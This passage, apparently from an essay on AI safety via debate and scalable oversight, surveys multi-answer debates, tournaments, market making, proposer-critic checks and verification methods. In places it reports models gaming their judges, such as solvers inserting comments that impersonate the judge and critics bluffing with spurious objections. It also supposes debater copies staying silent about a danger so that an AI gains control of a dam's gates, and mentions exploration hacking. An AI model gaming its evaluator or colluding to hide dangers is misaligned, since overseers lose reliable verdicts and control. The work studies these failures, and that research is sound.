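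1 − (1 − s)^n.

If s is 0.4, at least one of two answers is correct 64% of the time, and at least one of five is correct about 92% of the time. If the answers are all right or all wrong together, the figure stays at 40% however many there are.

Copies of one model usually fall in between. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives only an upper limit when the answers are correlated. They found that a model's attempts at any one question are almost independent. The correlation comes from some questions being much harder than others. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 0.4, but two answers include a correct one on 48% of the questions, five do so on about 50%, and a thousand would do no better. To exceed 50%, the developer needs debaters that fail on different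 questions.

### A harder choice for the judge

Someone still has to pick the correct answer out of the list. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), language models predicted a particular person's stance on an issue. When Gemini Flash produced a varied list, the list included the right stance 73.2% of the time, but the model selected it in only 34.8% of those cases, or about 25% overall. A method that looked for agreement among similar answers included the right stance 33.8% of the time and selected it in 81% of those cases, or about 27% overall, so more than doubling the coverage did not improve overall accuracy. Nobody argued for the candidate answers in this study, and a debate might have improved the selection.

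Each extra answer also gives the judge another chance to be fooled by a falsehood. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side named the guilty suspect or an innocent one. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

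A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each answer independently has a 40% chance of being correct, a 54% chance of being an ordinary falsehood that loses to any correct answer, and a 6% chance of being a falsehood that the judge prefers to everything else. With n answers, the judge picks a correct one with probability 0.94^n − 0.54^n.

| Number of answers | At least one is correct | The judge picks a correct one |
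|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 29% |

These percentages are invented, but for any judge who can be fooled in this way, adding answers beyond some number does harm. Good opponents could raise that number by exposing some of the persuasive falsehoods.

### Several debaters at once

The most direct design gives each answer its own debater and has the judge choose one winner. This weakens the opposition between debaters, because two out of three can both gain by taking wins from the third. Suppose three debaters disagree about how many primes are below 100. Alice gives the correct answer, 25, and would win 80% of the time, while Bob (26) and Carol (27) would each win 10%. If Bob and Carol stop criticising each other and both attack Alice, her share might fall to 60%, and theirs would double to 20% each.

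Irving and colleagues discussed a different game with many players, in which a new pair of debaters speaks at each step. This helps because a later speaker has no reason to defend an earlier speaker's lie. But the judge has to decide who did better at each step, which can be much harder than judging a whole debate. For example, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

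Their other reasons for preferring two players concern training. If the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game fit in a table, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. With more players, finding an equilibrium belongs to a larger class of problems, PPAD, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder. The most impressive self-play results had also come from zero-sum games. Irving and colleagues still thought that a game with many players might be the stronger method if developers could solve these problems, because such a game can imitate any two-player debate and they knew of no natural way to do the reverse.

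Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep two debaters but let the judge choose from a longer list. In *iMAD* (2025), a system for improving models' accuracy, the judge reads two sides and can then name any of the available options. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) instead requires the judge to pick one of the two agents' answers. In the pixel game where both programs misread a 3, a judge following *iMAD*'s rule could answer 3, but it would have to work that out largely on its own because neither program had argued for it.

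### Tournaments

A tournament can compare many answers while keeping each debate between two. With eight answers, a knockout takes seven debates, and a round robin, in which every answer meets every other, takes 28. The Swiss system, which pairs answers with similar records in each round, would take 12. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used it to rank debaters, and it could also rank answers.

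*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes that the result of a knockout can depend on the draw. Suppose four debaters say there are 25, 26, 27 and 28 primes below 100. The debater for 26 has a trick that beats 25 but loses to the other two. The debater for 25 beats 27 and 28, who are evenly matched. In a knockout, 25 wins unless it meets 26 in the first round, which happens in one draw out of three. In a round robin, 25 comes first with two wins, while 27 and 28 average one and a half each and 26 gets one.

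Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, worked out how reliable a knockout can be. A language model writes N solutions, compares the two in each match K times, and advances the one it prefers more often. Suppose each solution is correct with probability p, and in any pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, a single comparison favours the correct one with probability at least c, where c is above one half. The probability that the final winner is wrong is then at most

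(1 − p)^N + R × e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²),

where R is the number of rounds. The first term is the probability that no solution is correct, and the second allows for bad verdicts. With p = 0.4, c = 0.8, eight solutions and 25 comparisons per match, the terms are about 1.7% and 3.3%, so the winner is wrong at most 5% of the time. Further comparisons reduce only the second term.

The condition on c has to hold for every such pair. If a false solution beats a correct one in 70% of comparisons, repeating the comparison makes the false one more likely to win overall. Ranking solutions by their average win rate can tolerate a few misjudged pairs, but it still fails if a false solution wins unusually often against all the other solutions. The model in these tournaments compared written solutions without a debate. Holding a debate for each match might raise c, but it would take much more computation.

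A tournament among false answers also produces a winner, which may even be undefeated. The probabilities from a tournament can mislead too. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a model that handles long lists by elimination. It divides 41 candidates into three groups, takes the two most probable from each, and assigns probabilities to the six finalists. If it gives a finalist 90%, that figure holds only if the right answer is among the six.

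### An advocate for "none of these"

A debater could instead argue that every proposed answer is wrong. If the options are A, B and "none of these", at least one must be true, so ruling out two proves the third. A debater who wins only if both A and B are wrong has a reason to look for flaws in both. A judge who can abstain may also reject both, but allowing abstention doesn't by itself give any debater that reason.

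The other debaters would also have to argue differently. In the earlier example, Alice's attack on B raised the probability of A to 0.41 and that of "neither" to 0.55. That was enough to beat Bob, but Alice would lose to an advocate for "none of these", so she would need evidence for A itself.

The advocate has a harder job than an ordinary debater because it has to find a fatal flaw in every answer. If casting doubt on each answer were enough, "none of these" would often defeat a correct answer. The advocate could also win by naming a better answer, but a developer who had that answer could have entered it in the debate. An advocate who shares the other debaters' belief that 51 is prime won't notice that 26 and 27 are both wrong.

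The question must also set a standard that every answer could fail. "None of these" can be the answer to "Which of these trips, if any, is safe after my operation?" but not to "Which of these is best?", because one of the traveller's destinations must be at least as good as the rest. If there is only one trip to debate, the advocate of "none of these" becomes the critic in a proposer-critic debate.

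### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed training two models, a predictor and an adversary, instead of assigning answers to debaters.

1. The predictor assigns a probability to every answer that a human judge might eventually give.
2. The adversary makes the argument that it expects to change this prediction the most.
3. The predictor takes the argument into account and predicts again.
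4. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing.
5. The judge reads the arguments and answers, and training rewards the predictor for having predicted that answer.

After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The predictor is like a market maker setting prices, and the adversary is like a trader who can profit by moving them. A stable prediction suggests that no remaining argument would change the judge's mind.

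Suppose the predictor expects the judge to say that there are 26 or 27 primes below 100. The adversary can gain by showing that 51 and 91 are not prime, which leads the judge to 25, an answer nobody had been defending. Hubinger argues that a debate exposes the judge only to the two most convincing positions, whereas market making covers every potentially convincing one. Michael and colleagues think this difference may be minor, because debaters trained to choose their own answers should reach the same answer. That holds only if training leads debaters to switch to the truth.

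Market making has some of the same weaknesses as debate. If neither model detects that 51 isn't prime, the market settles on a wrong answer. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones. The adversary must also optimize only for its immediate reward, because otherwise it could get more reward by releasing information in tiny pieces.

A critic in the online discussion of the proposal argued that market making is weaker than debate because the judge has to reach the right conclusion instead of choosing the better of two arguments. For example, if a judge can add only two numbers at a time, debaters can settle the sum of 1,000 numbers in about ten rounds by repeatedly halving the part they dispute, while the judge might need about 1,000 steps with market making.

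Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's totals for each half of the list, so the judge would only have to check one addition. The critic answered that the judge would then have to trust predictions that might support each other in a circle. The predictor could justify "2 + 5 = 8" by "8 − 5 = 2", and vice versa. The critic also doubted that predictions would settle if some argument could always change the judge's mind.

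Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of market making. One copy of a model estimated the probability that an answer was right, and another copy argued to change that estimate. This continued for up to ten estimates. On five sets of questions, the Qwen models' final estimates were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate on average than their first ones. The GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on four sets and lost 1 on the fifth. Market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate. But every question had only two possible answers, so the experiment didn't test the method's main attraction, its ability to consider many answers.

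### Debating unrelated claims

Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the debaters don't have to answer the same question. In the 2020 discussion about judging debates, Demski described a version with two possibly unrelated claims, each with a defender and a critic. The defender of the first claim and the critic of the second form one team, and the other two debaters form the opposing team. The judge decides which team did better.

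This avoids the problem of copies giving the same answer and having nothing to argue about. The judge also doesn't need to work out whether two answers are really different, or whether both could be true. In Demski's example, one debater might answer a question about large-scale irrigation in terms of engineering and the other in terms of economics. After training, a user would ask the model to defend a claim such as "I will follow the first suggestion you make."

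Shah replied that the case for debate rests on having two equally matched players with a reason to find each other's flaws, and never depended much on a shared question. But Shah thought a shared question does make comparison easier, though still difficult. If one team defends "there are 26 primes below 100" and the other defends a claim about irrigation, the judge has to compare performances on different subjects. Refuting one claim also provides no evidence for the other. Garrabrant's design may help with training, but a user learns even less from who won than in an ordinary debate.

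### Experiments with three or more answers

Debate experiments usually offer only two answers, but Bowman expected open-ended questions to need other mechanisms. In their debates about detective stories, Liu and colleagues had one debater accuse the culprit and the other accuse the innocent suspect readers most distrusted.

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) kept all the answer options, up to ten per question. Three, five or seven AI agents discussed each question, and each agent chose its own answer. In the version with a judge, GPT-5-mini scored every agent's argument out of 40, and the answer whose supporters had the highest average score led. If the same answer led again after a second round, it won. Otherwise, the agents' votes could decide.

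When three copies of a small model, Phi-4, debated four-option questions, having a judge decide the answer got 67.2% of them right, more than any of the voting rules. Bilgin and colleagues attribute this to the judge, GPT-5-mini, being a stronger model than the agents. In scalable oversight the judge is weaker than the agents, and GPT-5-mini may have picked many of the right answers without relying on the debate.

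Their other methods used voting instead of a judge. On ten-option questions, seven copies of Qwen2.5 reached 53.8% under the best rule, compared with 51.4% for a single copy. Voting can also become less accurate as the number of voters grows. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and a particular wrong answer 46% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always choose the wrong one.

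A judge can overrule such a vote, but may also overrule a correct one. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined 181 cases in which the most common of a model's plans was wrong but a correct plan was among the top three. An AI verifier, working without a debate, picked the correct plan in 90 of them, compared with the 66 expected by chance. But in other cases it rejected the most common plan when that plan was right, and it did so often enough to do more harm than good overall.

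None of these experiments measured what a judge does when every debated answer is wrong, and none assigned an agent to argue for "none of these". In Bilgin and colleagues' experiments, the debate ended if all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, so the judge, GPT-5-mini, never scored their arguments, even if that answer was wrong.

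## Testing one claim by itself

A judge can also test an answer without comparing it to a rival. In a proposer-critic debate, one AI gives an answer, another assesses it, and the judge rules on whether it is correct. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100. Bob, the critic, can challenge this without giving his own count by showing that one of the numbers Alice counted, such as 51, isn't prime. The judge can then reject 26, even though nobody has mentioned the correct count, 25.

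Either 26 is the right count or it isn't, so one side of this debate is always right. But a judge who rejects 26 still doesn't know the right count.

A single answer also gives the debaters something to argue about. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that they soon gave up on debates between two proposers. If the judge scores each debater only on its own answer, neither has a reason to engage with the other.

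Some designs let the critic agree with the proposer, which can leave a wrong answer unopposed. Others reward the critic only when the judge rejects the answer, which gives it an incentive to attack correct answers too.

### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require a model to infer a rule from example grids and produce an exact output grid. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic was free to agree or disagree with it, both made speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged the solution. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

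They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct answers with its performance on incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. On the puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted, a judge that did so would be right about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The last two columns of the table show the share of all the judge's verdicts that accepted a wrong answer.

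| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
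| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the differences in the other two could be due to chance. In those three, false acceptances as a share of all verdicts fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Most of the answers were correct, so the drop is larger among wrong answers alone. The Gemini judge went from accepting about 49% of wrong answers to 22%, the Opus judge from 70% to 47%, and the Qwen judge from 61% to 33%. These judges rarely rejected a correct answer in either condition.

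The three successful pairings met both conditions: the critic was better than an unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In these pairings, judges did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts researchers reviewed, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself.

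The size of the gain also depended on how good the judge was alone. A simpler prompt improved the larger Qwen judge's performance in consultancy and cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and a judge as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help. Letting the debaters reply to each other didn't help either, and all the benefit came from the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement.

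In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.746 after a debate, but 0.750 when it saw the solution with no speeches. Debate did better than consultancy there only because the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score.

One commenter objected that a critic who is allowed to agree isn't a real opponent, so this is a more elaborate grading system rather than adversarial debate. That seems fair. It doesn't undermine the result for anyone who wants a better verdict on a finished answer, but the experiment can't show what happens when critics learn to win.

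### Training a critic to win

At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues did train their critic, in the mathematics experiment described earlier. The solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than Alice for most of the training.

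The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one run that rewarded Alice for matching them. That run gives a rough estimate of the best result a judge's rewards could achieve.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true ones, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without the correct answers, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

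Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

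Bob learned tricks too. To stop him from winning with long critiques, the researchers limited them to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding the limit. At 150 words he became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and another told him to argue as strongly as he could against every solution, but training led to the same behaviour with both. Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The word limits kept these tactics from dominating but left less room to explain a subtle error.

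A concurrent study by Wells, Velja and colleagues had a more mixed result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and this problem grew worse during training. They point out that the model in that study had nearly mastered its easier problems before training, and that the experimenters had weakened it by restricting its reasoning. But DeepMind's own critics also fooled the judge until the researchers limited how much they could write, so DeepMind's harder problems were probably not the only reason for its better result.

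A proposer can improve even while the verdicts get worse. If the critic attacks every solution and the judge rejects most of them, correct solutions may still survive slightly more often than incorrect ones, which provides a training signal. But someone relying on a particular verdict would be much worse off, because the judge would reject many correct solutions.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge scored highest. On some programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but also selecting the critic's most effective arguments made no clear difference. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside Alice brought no benefit. The results may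 differ because choosing among a few dozen solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a relative verdict. They showed the judge two of Alice's solutions, without a critic, and rewarded the one the judge preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would protect the judge from being fooled by an incorrect one. Instead, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, but it is some evidence that asking which answer is better can make a judge easier to fool.

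### How many accepted answers are correct?

Even with an absolute verdict, you still need to know how often answers are correct in the first place. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers when 600 are correct and when 100 are correct.

| | 600 correct | 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 540 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 180 |
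| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 87% | 33% |

The judge is equally skilled in both cases. In the second there are simply many more wrong answers to accept by mistake. If a share p of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share a of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then

P(correct, given that the judge accepts) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The judges in the experiments show the same effect. The Gemini judge in the study by Elasky and colleagues accepted every correct answer after a debate and about 22% of the wrong ones. Since 62.5% of the answers were correct, 88% of those it accepted were correct. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on questions where only 10% of answers were correct, about 33% of those it accepted would be correct.

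This is a problem for scalable oversight because developers can measure a judge's error rates only on questions whose answers they know, and proposers will often answer those more accurately than the questions developers need help with. When 10% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of the correct answers must accept only about 1% of the wrong ones for nine in ten accepted answers to be correct. None of the judges in these experiments came close to that.

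Even when most of the answers a judge accepts are wrong, its verdicts can still be useful for training, because a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward, and correct answers become more common as the proposer improves. This stops working if the proposer learns to produce the particular wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### When the critic is wrong too

If the proposer gives a wrong answer and the critic endorses it, this is the both-wrong case again, with nobody defending the truth, although only one answer is under discussion. This was common in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where the Gemini critic endorsed about 22% of the wrong answers and the Opus critic about 51%. The judges accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rates, 22% and 47%.

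Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often "rubber stamping" what their critics said, despite instructions to check the solution for themselves. In code problems with the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since critics tend to be wrong about the hard ones. Some may also come from pairing every judge with a critic from the same model family, since a judge from another family might not have missed the same errors.

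Critics also objected to correct answers, though less often. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the rule and predicted the same row as the proposer. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called the answer illegal. When the proposer quoted the row back, the critic repeated the objection.

A critic can also be right that an answer is wrong but give a false reason. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, one program should have printed 1 for input 0 but printed 4. The critic correctly said that the program failed on this input but wrongly claimed that it printed 0. The judge responded with a table in which the program treated 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

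The critic's mistake should not have mattered. Tracing the program with an input of 0 would have shown that the critic's verdict was right even though the output it gave was wrong. Refuting an objection removes one reason to reject an answer but doesn't show that the answer is correct. Judges may also stop listening to a critic who has been wrong before. At Arcadia Alignment, critics who couldn't reason in private often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge distrusted them.

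A different problem arises in training when the critic defeats a wrong answer with a false reason. The proposer rightly loses, but the critic earns a reward for bluffing and may bluff again when the answer is correct.

The judge also needs a precise definition of what it is testing. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning. Even after Bob exposed a real error, Alice could still have reached the right answer by luck, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. If the judge ruled on the reasoning instead, one exposed error would settle the verdict, but researchers would then need a reliable way to grade reasoning to measure the judge's accuracy.

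### Checking a debate's winner

A developer can combine the two kinds of verdict by letting two answers compete and then testing the winner by itself. The second stage needs a critic that has no answer of its own to defend and wins only if the judge rejects the answer being tested.

In the earlier example, neither answer was correct in 30% of debates, and the winner was correct in about 60% of all debates. Suppose the second judge accepts 90% of correct winners and 20% of wrong ones. Then 87% of the answers it accepts are correct, but the developer loses a tenth of the correct winners and gets no answer in 38% of debates.

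The 20% is probably too low. A wrong answer that reaches the second stage has already persuaded one judge, so it is likely to be more persuasive than a typical wrong answer. If the second judge accepts 50% of the wrong winners instead of 20%, only 73% of accepted answers are correct.

Using a different model as the second judge may not solve this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that trained against one AI judge and learned to produce misleading outputs that the judge rated highly. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses another AI judge. A second check is most useful when it fails on different answers from the first, as a person, a separately developed model or a mechanical test might.

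Testing only the winner also misses correct answers that lost. In the same example, the judge picks the wrong answer over the correct one in about 10% of debates, so testing the loser too makes sense when the second stage rejects the winner. Testing both answers from the start would require more tests, but a correct answer would be tested even if it lost the comparison.

### Checks that need no honest debater

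Some checks work however dishonest or mistaken the AI is. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A developer can run a program on test cases without asking anyone whether the program works.

Zhang and colleagues study how a person could build up such checks in a conversation with a single AI. The claim stays fixed while the person asks for details and tests them, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it once enough tests have passed. If each test has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, the person can limit the risk of accepting a false claim to a level chosen in advance, and nothing the AI says can raise that risk.

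Suppose someone claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random will reveal the conflict only 1% of the time, so random checks are a poor way to find it. Random checks save work when a false claim would fail many of them. Freivalds' check does this for matrix multiplication. Instead of repeating the calculation, the checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product fails at least half the time, so it passes five checks at most about 3% of the time.

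People also make mistakes when they check. If someone does each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake makes a true claim fail, they will wrongly reject about 10% of true claims after five checks and 87% after 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of checks that keeps both false rejections and false acceptances low. When they simulated the process with an AI in place of the person, the answers the AI accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

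Another approach is to train models to give answers that are easier to check. In prover-verifier games, a model learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can evaluate. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and others in which this training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. They also describe self-proving models, which must convince a fixed verification program of each answer. The program is designed to reject false answers from any model, so poor training leads to fewer accepted answers rather than more false ones.

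Single-prover proofs offer the same protection for long computations that need many human judgements, provided that a few wrong judgements wouldn't change the result. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make these proofs more efficient by relying on a developer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The prover works out the whole computation, including a claimed answer for each human judgement, but doesn't send it. The verifier asks about one part, restores the prover to the moment before the question, and asks about another. The prover can't adjust its second reply to fit the first because it has no record of the first.

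Guan and colleagues tried this on computations that used an image classifier like the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment. The largest computation consulted the classifier 67 million times. The verifier typically consulted it about 76 times, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Checking 76 random answers can give that much assurance only if roughly 30% of the classifier's answers would have to be wrong to change the result, so these computations must have been very robust. The verifier also loses this protection if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

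These methods establish only what their tests cover. A proof checker can confirm a formal theorem, but Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem may not match the original claim in words. Tests can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues had AI models review the 1,140 programming tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark, they found problems in 646. One test required three files with the same name in one folder, which is impossible, so it failed every correct program. A critic could truthfully say that a good program would fail such a test. In the team's earlier experiments on these tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced the difference to faulty tests and unclear instructions.

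Single-prover proofs also require the verifier to be able to describe the computation, even if it is too long to carry out. Counting primes meets this requirement, but choosing a country's energy policy does not, because nobody has a procedure for it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any such protocol could work when the verifier has no description.

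## When both proposed actions are unsafe

When a debate is about what to do, a judge can choose an unsafe plan without believing anything false. Suppose a storm is filling a reservoir, and the dam's operator asks two AI debaters how to lower the water. Alice proposes opening the main gate, which would flood an expected 10 homes. Bob proposes cutting a channel through the bank, which would flood an expected 100. The operator's rules allow an expected harm of at most 1 home.

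A judge who prefers Alice's plan has ranked the two plans correctly, because hers would do a tenth as much harm as Bob's. But her plan would still do ten times as much harm as the limit allows. If Bob had proposed a plan that would flood 1,000 homes, Alice would have won more easily with the same plan.

The honest-debater condition can hold even when both plans are unsafe. If the question is "Which plan is safer?", Alice can defend the correct answer well, and the debate can work perfectly yet still select a plan that floods ten homes. If the question is "Which plan meets the limit?", both debaters are wrong because neither plan does. Only a question about a single plan, such as "Does Alice's plan meet the limit?", is certain to have a correct side and an answer from which the operator can learn what the rules require.

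### When "do nothing" is an option

The operator could include leaving the dam alone as an option in every debate. If the storm is passing and the dam will hold, doing nothing floods no homes and beats both plans. This makes the comparison more useful because, if at least one option meets the limit and the judge ranks the harms correctly, the least harmful option must meet it too.

But suppose the storm is getting worse, and doing nothing carries a 5% chance that the dam will fail and flood 1,000 homes. The expected harm of doing nothing is then 50 homes, so Alice's plan is the least harmful of the three options, though none of them meets the limit. If there is no time to find a better plan, the operator should probably open the gate. The verdict should still be "the least harmful of three unsafe options" rather than "safe", because an operator who hears that will evacuate the homes downstream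 and keep looking for alternatives. A judge who abstains leaves the dam as it is, so the threshold rule would count the expected harm of abstaining as 50 homes.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method for choosing an AI agent's actions in which the agent always has a fallback, such as doing nothing or taking the action with the least known harm. Several overseers score each possible action, and the method penalises an action more the further its scores are from the fallback's. The penalty gets heavier after a bad outcome and lighter after a good one. If it gets heavy enough, the agent always chooses the fallback.

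Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes down to a target the user sets, provided sufficiently cautious behaviour is safe. If the target is 5% and the fallback turns out badly 10% of the time, extra caution won't reach the target. Somebody therefore has to check the fallback against a fixed standard before using it to judge everything else.

### Why neither debater may mention a danger

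In a zero-sum game, each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's plan. Bob should point out that Alice's plan would flood 10 homes, and Alice that his would flood 100. A judge who hears both figures and knows the limit has enough information to reject both plans, even if the judge's only task is to pick a winner.

This incentive is much weaker when the plans share a danger. Suppose both would send water past a chemical store, causing a leak as harmful as flooding another 200 homes. The totals become 210 and 300, so Alice's plan is still better by 90. If she mentions the store, she uses up a statement criticising her own plan. Bob gains nothing by mentioning it if the judge will rank the plans correctly without it. He might gain if the judge makes mistakes when plans look similar, because 210 and 300 are closer in proportion than 10 and 100.

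A debater defending "do nothing" would have a good reason to mention the store, since leaving the gates shut doesn't send water past it. The critic in a proposer-critic debate about Alice's plan alone would too. In both cases, the danger counts against only one side. Neither arrangement helps if no debater knows about the store.

Debaters might also keep quiet about a danger that affects only one plan. Suppose Alice's plan would give an AI system permanent control of the gates, and both debaters are copies of a model that wants this. They share this interest even though their rewards are zero-sum, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Bob expects to win 10% of the time if he says nothing and 60% if he exposes the danger, so speaking up raises his expected reward from −0.8 to 0.2. But it also cuts the chance that Alice's plan wins from 90% to 40%. If he values control of the gates at more than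 2, this outweighs the extra reward and he will stay silent. Training should reinforce speaking up, but only if Bob sometimes tries it, and a model engaged in exploration hacking would avoid trying.

### Training data with two harmful responses

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem when they train models on comparisons between two responses. A common method gives each response a score R and predicts that people will prefer response y to response z with probability

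σ(R(y) − R(z)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 1,000 to both would leave the prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show where harmful responses end and safe ones begin.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled for whether the answer is safe, and separate comparisons of which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The team used the labels to train a model that scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Zero on this scale was about the point where people grading answers for safety stopped considering them unsafe.

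Researchers still use the dataset, and its comparisons can mislead anyone who ignores the labels. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 of its pairs and found that 82.2% of the "chosen" (safer) responses were unsafe. If the rankings were right, the other response in those pairs was unsafe too. Ji and colleagues deliberately collected harmful prompts and used models without safety training, so this proportion isn't typical of current chatbots. But training on such a pair teaches a model to favour one harmful response over another when it should give neither.

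*SafeDPO*, a training method by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), uses safety labels to correct comparisons of helpfulness.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverses the preference |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in a more general method. They explain that ranking two responses provides no useful training signal when a safe model would almost never give either one. But if the pair is discarded, the model doesn't learn from the labels that both responses are unsafe.

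The proof behind *SafeDPO* assumes that the original model has at least some minimum chance of giving a safe response to every prompt. That response can often be a refusal, which is the chatbot's equivalent of "do nothing" for the dam. But refusing can also cause harm, for instance when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

Developers could similarly discard debates in which neither plan meets the limit. But the people and AI models who labeled *PKU-SafeRLHF* could read a short answer and see whether it was harmful. If a plan is too complicated for the judge to assess directly, developers would need something like a proposer-critic debate on each plan to get an absolute verdict.

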